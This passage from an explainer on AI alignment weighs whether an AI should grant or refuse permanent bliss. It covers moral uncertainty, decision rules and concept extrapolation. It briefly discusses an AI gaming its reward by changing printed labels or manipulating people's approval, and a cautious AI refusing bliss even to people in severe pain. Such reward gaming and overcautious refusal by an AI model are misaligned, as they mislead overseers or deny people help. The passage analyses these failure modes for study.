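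The curse may not apply to permanent bliss, because people imagined it long before any reward model could score it. But the curse does apply if the AI searches through possible kinds of bliss for the one with the highest score.

Permanence is a separate reason for caution, even when the estimate is unbiased. Suppose there is an 80% chance that bliss is worth 10 points a year and a 20% chance that it is worth −20, and a ten-year study would show which. For someone with 50 years to live, entering bliss now is worth 200 points on average, while waiting for the study and entering only if the result is good is worth 320. In this example, waiting is better unless the chance that bliss is good exceeds 91%. But if the study shows nothing and the person then enters bliss anyway, the average is 160 points, which is 40 less than entering now.

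### What refusal costs

In the earlier calculations, ordinary life scored 0 on every hypothesis. The AI subtracted points from bliss for uncertainty, but none from ordinary life, which might include years of depression or chronic pain. Refusing bliss therefore seemed to do no harm. Anyone who died during the ten-year study would also lose the whole benefit, if there was one.

The philosopher David Pearce has argued since the 1990s that people should use technology to abolish suffering. HedWeb's *Objections*, part of his work *The Hedonistic Imperative*, answers the worry that humanity might get "stuck" in a state that is better than today's but far from the best. Pearce takes the worry seriously, but replies that natural selection has produced so many dreadful states that even a severely sub-optimal outcome would be ethically far preferable to the status quo. This directly answers the argument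 from permanence, since being stuck is harmful only compared with what would have happened otherwise. The reply works only if the new state is better, however, and a cautious AI refuses because it might be wrong about that.

Pearce now thinks the biggest obstacle to his project is status quo bias, a preference for the way things are just because they are that way. On HedWeb he asks us to imagine meeting an alien civilization whose members live on gradients of lifelong bliss, and asks what we would urge them to do. Few people would advise the aliens to bring back misery. If we wouldn't recommend misery to them, it is hard to see why we should insist on keeping it ourselves.

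One answer is that leaving something behind differs from never having had it. Nebel argues in *Status Quo Bias, Rationality, and Conservatism about Value* that a bias towards existing things of value can be fully rational. A parent who would not exchange their child for a slightly happier one is not reasoning badly. The aliens have no human friendships or half-finished projects to lose, so they can reasonably keep their bliss while we reasonably decline it. But this defence covers only things that are valuable, so it gives nobody a reason to hold on to chronic pain.

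Pearce wants moods that still rise and fall in response to events but never drop below neutral, which is not permanent bliss as defined here. EA Forum's *David Pearce* contrasts his aim with "indiscriminate maxed-out bliss", and according to HedWeb, the moods he proposes would preserve people's ability to function. If moods now range from −10 to 10, for example, raising them all by 11 points would give a range of 1 to 21 and keep every difference between them. Bad news would still feel worse than good news, and people would still have reasons to act. His argument therefore supports making people much happier, but not a state in which nobody pursues anything.

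### Uncertainty about facts and uncertainty about value

Some of the uncertainty about permanent bliss concerns facts, such as whether the feeling fades, whether anxiety returns at high intensity, and whether people in bliss can still recognize their families. Trials could reduce this uncertainty, but people might know exactly what a state is like and still be unsure whether it is good.

Hedonism is the view that only pleasure is good in itself for a person, and only pain is bad in itself. On this view, permanent bliss is about as good as a life can be. Robert Nozick's *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) offers a famous objection. Nozick imagines a machine that can give you any experience you like, such as writing a great novel, while you float in a tank with electrodes attached to your brain. You would not know you were in the tank. He thinks we would refuse to plug in for life, because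 we want to do things, to be a certain kind of person, and to have contact with a reality that people did not make.

Permanent bliss need not involve false beliefs, so the point about reality applies only if the bliss depends on an illusion. The other two points apply to anyone who stops acting and just feels wonderful. A hedonist can reply that our reluctance comes from doubts we are supposed to ignore, such as whether the machine might break. The hedonist can also reverse the example. Suppose you learn that you have been in the machine all along, and someone offers to unplug you. If you would hesitate, you are attached to your present life partly because it is familiar rather than because it is real. Nebel's argument also answers this, because you might be attached to the life you have without thinking that experience is all that matters.

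If researchers recorded everything about a thousand people who lived in bliss for ten years, a hedonist and a follower of Nozick could agree on every finding and still disagree about whether those people were living well. An AI that treated this disagreement as a lack of data would keep penalizing bliss while it waited for evidence that might never come.

A reward model trained on comparisons could lead to the opposite mistake. Suppose people read an accurate description of permanent bliss and 60% prefer it to ordinary life. The Bradley-Terry formula from the first section puts bliss ln(60/40), or about 0.4 points, above ordinary life. With enough annotators, the model's uncertainty about this number becomes very small, and the uncertainty penalty almost disappears. The AI might then pursue bliss for everyone, although 40% of people preferred ordinary life and nothing had shown that they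 were wrong.

If neither observation nor human advice could change the relative probabilities of competing theories of value, Dearnaley suggests keeping only one of them, chosen by a principle such as simplicity or openness to human correction. The choice of principle would matter a great deal for bliss. Simplicity would probably favour hedonism, one of the simplest moral theories, and remove the veto that Dearnaley otherwise gives to its rivals. Openness to correction would count against any theory on which people should enter a state where they can no longer object.

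The distinction between the two kinds of uncertainty is not perfectly sharp. People sometimes change their moral views after an experience, and someone who returned from a month of bliss might find hedonism more or less convincing. But neither that change of mind nor approval given during bliss would prove them right.

### Maximin and expected value

An AI that can't settle a moral question still has to act. Maximin chooses the option with the best worst case, like the worst-case planning in Lavaland. Maximizing expected value means multiplying an option's score under each theory by that theory's probability, adding up the results, and choosing the option with the highest total. The scores below are invented and put both theories on one scale, where 0 is a life with nothing good or bad in it.

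| Option | If hedonism is right | If Nozick is right | Worst case | Expected value at even odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary life, mostly good | 2 | 5 | 2 | 3.5 |
| Ordinary life, severe pain | −8 | −4 | −8 | −6 |
| Permanent bliss | 10 | −5 | −5 | 2.5 |

A person whose life is mostly good would refuse bliss under both expected value and maximin if hedonism were as likely to be true as false. Under expected value, they would choose bliss once hedonism was more than 56% likely. Maximin doesn't use probabilities, so under that rule they would refuse even if hedonism were 99% likely, when the expected values would be about 9.9 for bliss and 2 for ordinary life.

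For a person in severe pain, both rules choose bliss, because the worst case for staying in pain is worse than the worst case for bliss. So maximin does not always favour the status quo, but it does so much more strongly if ordinary life is the reference point, as in the previous section. For the person in pain, bliss is 18 points better than their present life if hedonism is right and 1 point worse if Nozick is right. With that reference point, the AI refuses because the lowest difference is −1. It avoids a possible loss of 1 point while giving up a possible gain of 18, which the rule does not count.

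A different weakness of expected value is that no one knows how to convert one theory's points into another's. If we multiply the hedonist scores by ten, bliss beats a mostly good life by 16 to 8, even when hedonism is only 20% likely. *When Goodharting Is Optimal* (2020) describes a similar problem in AI, where a system that is uncertain among several reward functions puts most of its effort into those that are easiest to maximize. Similarly, hedonism might dominate the decision only because permanent bliss would satisfy it very easily.

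The remedy proposed there is to rescale the reward functions so that the gap between bliss and ordinary life is the same size under both theories. The more probable theory then wins. This prevents an unlikely theory from dominating just because it assigns large values, but it also discards real differences in how much is at stake. Another approach is a moral parliament, in which each theory has delegates in proportion to its probability and the delegates bargain. Dale and Saad's *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment* discusses a parliamentary approach to AI alignment. Delegates for Nozick's view might accept temporary bliss for those who want it in return for a ban on permanent bliss. Neither maximin nor expected value can reach this compromise if the AI compares only the original two options.

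### Staying inside a concept or extending it

An AI could also check whether permanent bliss fits the concept of happiness people taught it. *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, MIRI's 2016 research agenda by Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, proposed teaching AI systems conservative concepts that exclude strange cases. In its example, a system learns to make screwdrivers from 10,000 examples of screwdrivers and 10,000 of other objects. If it learns the simplest possible concept, it may make tiny, useless screwdrivers because they are cheap to make. The narrowest possible concept would stop it from making any, since no new object exactly matches one it has seen. The researchers wanted something in between, but weren't sure what would count as a reasonable conservative concept.

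*Conservative concept* uses numbers to illustrate the range of concepts that can fit the same examples. If 3, 5, 13 and 19 are examples of an unknown category, the simplest rule is "all odd numbers", which also includes −1 and very large numbers. "Odd numbers between 3 and 19" is more conservative, and "prime numbers between 3 and 19" is more conservative still. A list of the four numbers would be even narrower, but it couldn't classify anything new. Similarly, the simplest concept of a good life might be "a happy life", which would include permanent bliss. A conservative concept would probably exclude it, because the good lives people have pointed to all had variety and aims, and none were permanently blissful.

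Staying with familiar things is not always safe. *Conservative concept* describes an AI that learned its goal from smiling faces and tries to produce smiles only in ways that already exist. It might give people heroin, an existing drug, and refuse to invent anything new, so it would reject even a harmless new form of bliss. The article presents conservatism as only one component of a safe system and suggests that the AI could flag unusual steps for a person to check.

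Taylor and colleagues also wanted AI systems to detect when their training data leave a question open. They retold a story about a neural network that seemed to distinguish Soviet from American tanks but had learned to tell sunny photographs from cloudy ones. A better system would detect that its training data included no Soviet tanks on cloudy days, and would ask people how to classify one. For bliss, the missing examples are people who are intensely happy and have stopped pursuing anything.

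Stuart Armstrong, a co-author of the work on riggable learning described earlier, thinks an AI must go further and learn to extend its concepts to new cases. *Concept Extrapolation* (Franklin, Gorman and colleagues, 2023), which he co-wrote, uses the example of death. People once defined death as the heart stopping, because permanent unresponsiveness and decay of the brain always followed. Then surgeons learned to transplant hearts. A police AI with the old definition would arrest the surgeons for murder, so the concept had to change to something like brain death. An AI that avoided every case its old concept didn't cover would have kept patients from getting new hearts, and some would have died as a result.

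In AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022), a podcast interview, Armstrong describes a toy version of the problem. An AI learns from pictures of smiling people labelled "happy" and unsmiling people labelled "sad", with the words printed on the pictures. The reward could depend on the faces or on the words. Once the AI can change the words, it could display "happy" without a smiling face. Armstrong says the AI should generate both possible goals and find out which one people meant, rather than choose the easier one.

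This method would be useful in the case of permanent bliss. In ordinary life, feeling happy mostly goes along with a life going well, and people call both "happiness". Under permanent bliss, someone could have the feeling without their life going well, so the AI should generate one goal based on the feeling, which is close to hedonism, and another based on the life, which is close to Nozick's view. This would turn a vague uncertainty about an unfamiliar state into a question that people can understand, but it wouldn't answer the question.

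The question of whether refusing bliss would be a mistake may have no single answer. Armstrong says that some concepts have one clear successor and others have several. The old idea of temperature, for example, led both to a quantity in physics and to the study of how heat feels. Similarly, *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy* suggests that there may be no objectively correct way to extend our existing moral practices to the use of pigs in medical experiments, yet we still care a great deal how it is done. Armstrong's more hopeful example is "all men are created equal", which its writers did not apply to women but which later generations extended to women's right to vote. He also accepts that extension can fail when there are too many possibilities and a wrong choice would be too harmful, and permanent bliss may be such a case. Armstrong (2026), in *Value generalisation Theory of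 Change*, still lists a working solution as something for a funded research team to produce.

Developers can't avoid the problem by choosing the right moment to stop shaping an AI's desires. If the desires keep adapting to the reward, the AI will come to want whatever earns reward, including approval from people it has altered. If developers stop shaping them early, the AI may still want something like human flourishing, but its idea of flourishing will shift as it learns more about the world. A person who wonders whether permanent bliss is flourishing can imagine it and notice how they feel, but an AI without human moral reactions has only its learned associations and could reach a conclusion people would find plainly wrong.

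### Short, reversible steps

People might be able to try bliss temporarily before deciding whether to make it permanent. Volunteers could spend an hour in bliss, return to normal, and report on it some weeks later. If they and independent observers were satisfied, the next trial could last a day, then a month, then a year. Dearnaley recommends this general approach, in which an AI looks for safe tests that need few resources and could widen the range of goals it is willing to consider. Reports given after the return would also be more trustworthy than reports from inside, because the volunteers would again have their ordinary wants and worries. The trials would delay permanent bliss, which would be hardest on people in severe pain. Both rules in the table favoured bliss for these people, so there is a good argument for offering them the first places.

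Trials cannot rule out small risks. If 1,000 people each spent a year in bliss and none came to serious harm, we could be about 95% confident that the risk is below 0.3% a year. Over 50 years, a risk of 0.3% a year adds up to 14%. This calculation also assumes the risk is the same every year, but a harm that begins in the eleventh year would not appear in a ten-year trial.

No trial could reproduce permanence. Every volunteer would know the experience was going to end, and would later remember it from the outside. Part of the experience's value might come from the contrast with ordinary life, or from what people did with their renewed energy afterwards. Similarly, a holiday can be wonderful partly because people have a home to return to, and no number of successful holidays would show that they should never go home. A trial also can't test how bad it is to lose the option of leaving, since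 every volunteer keeps that option.

Gradual steps can also lead somewhere nobody would have chosen at the start. A volunteer who has spent a month in bliss may judge the next step by different standards from someone who has never tried it. After ten steps, the person giving approval might share few values with the original volunteer. DeepSeek's changing reference policy allowed a similar drift. As a safeguard, people who had never taken part could also review each step, although they would know less about what the experience was like.

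Reversible trials could lead to reversible bliss, and making it permanent may add little. Suppose people spent 51 weeks of every year in bliss and one week outside it, when they could decide whether to go back. They would spend 98% as much time in bliss as they would if it were permanent, and could still correct a mistake. The time outside would need to be long enough for their ordinary judgement to return. Otherwise they might keep going back for the same reason the woman with the implanted electrode kept it near full power.
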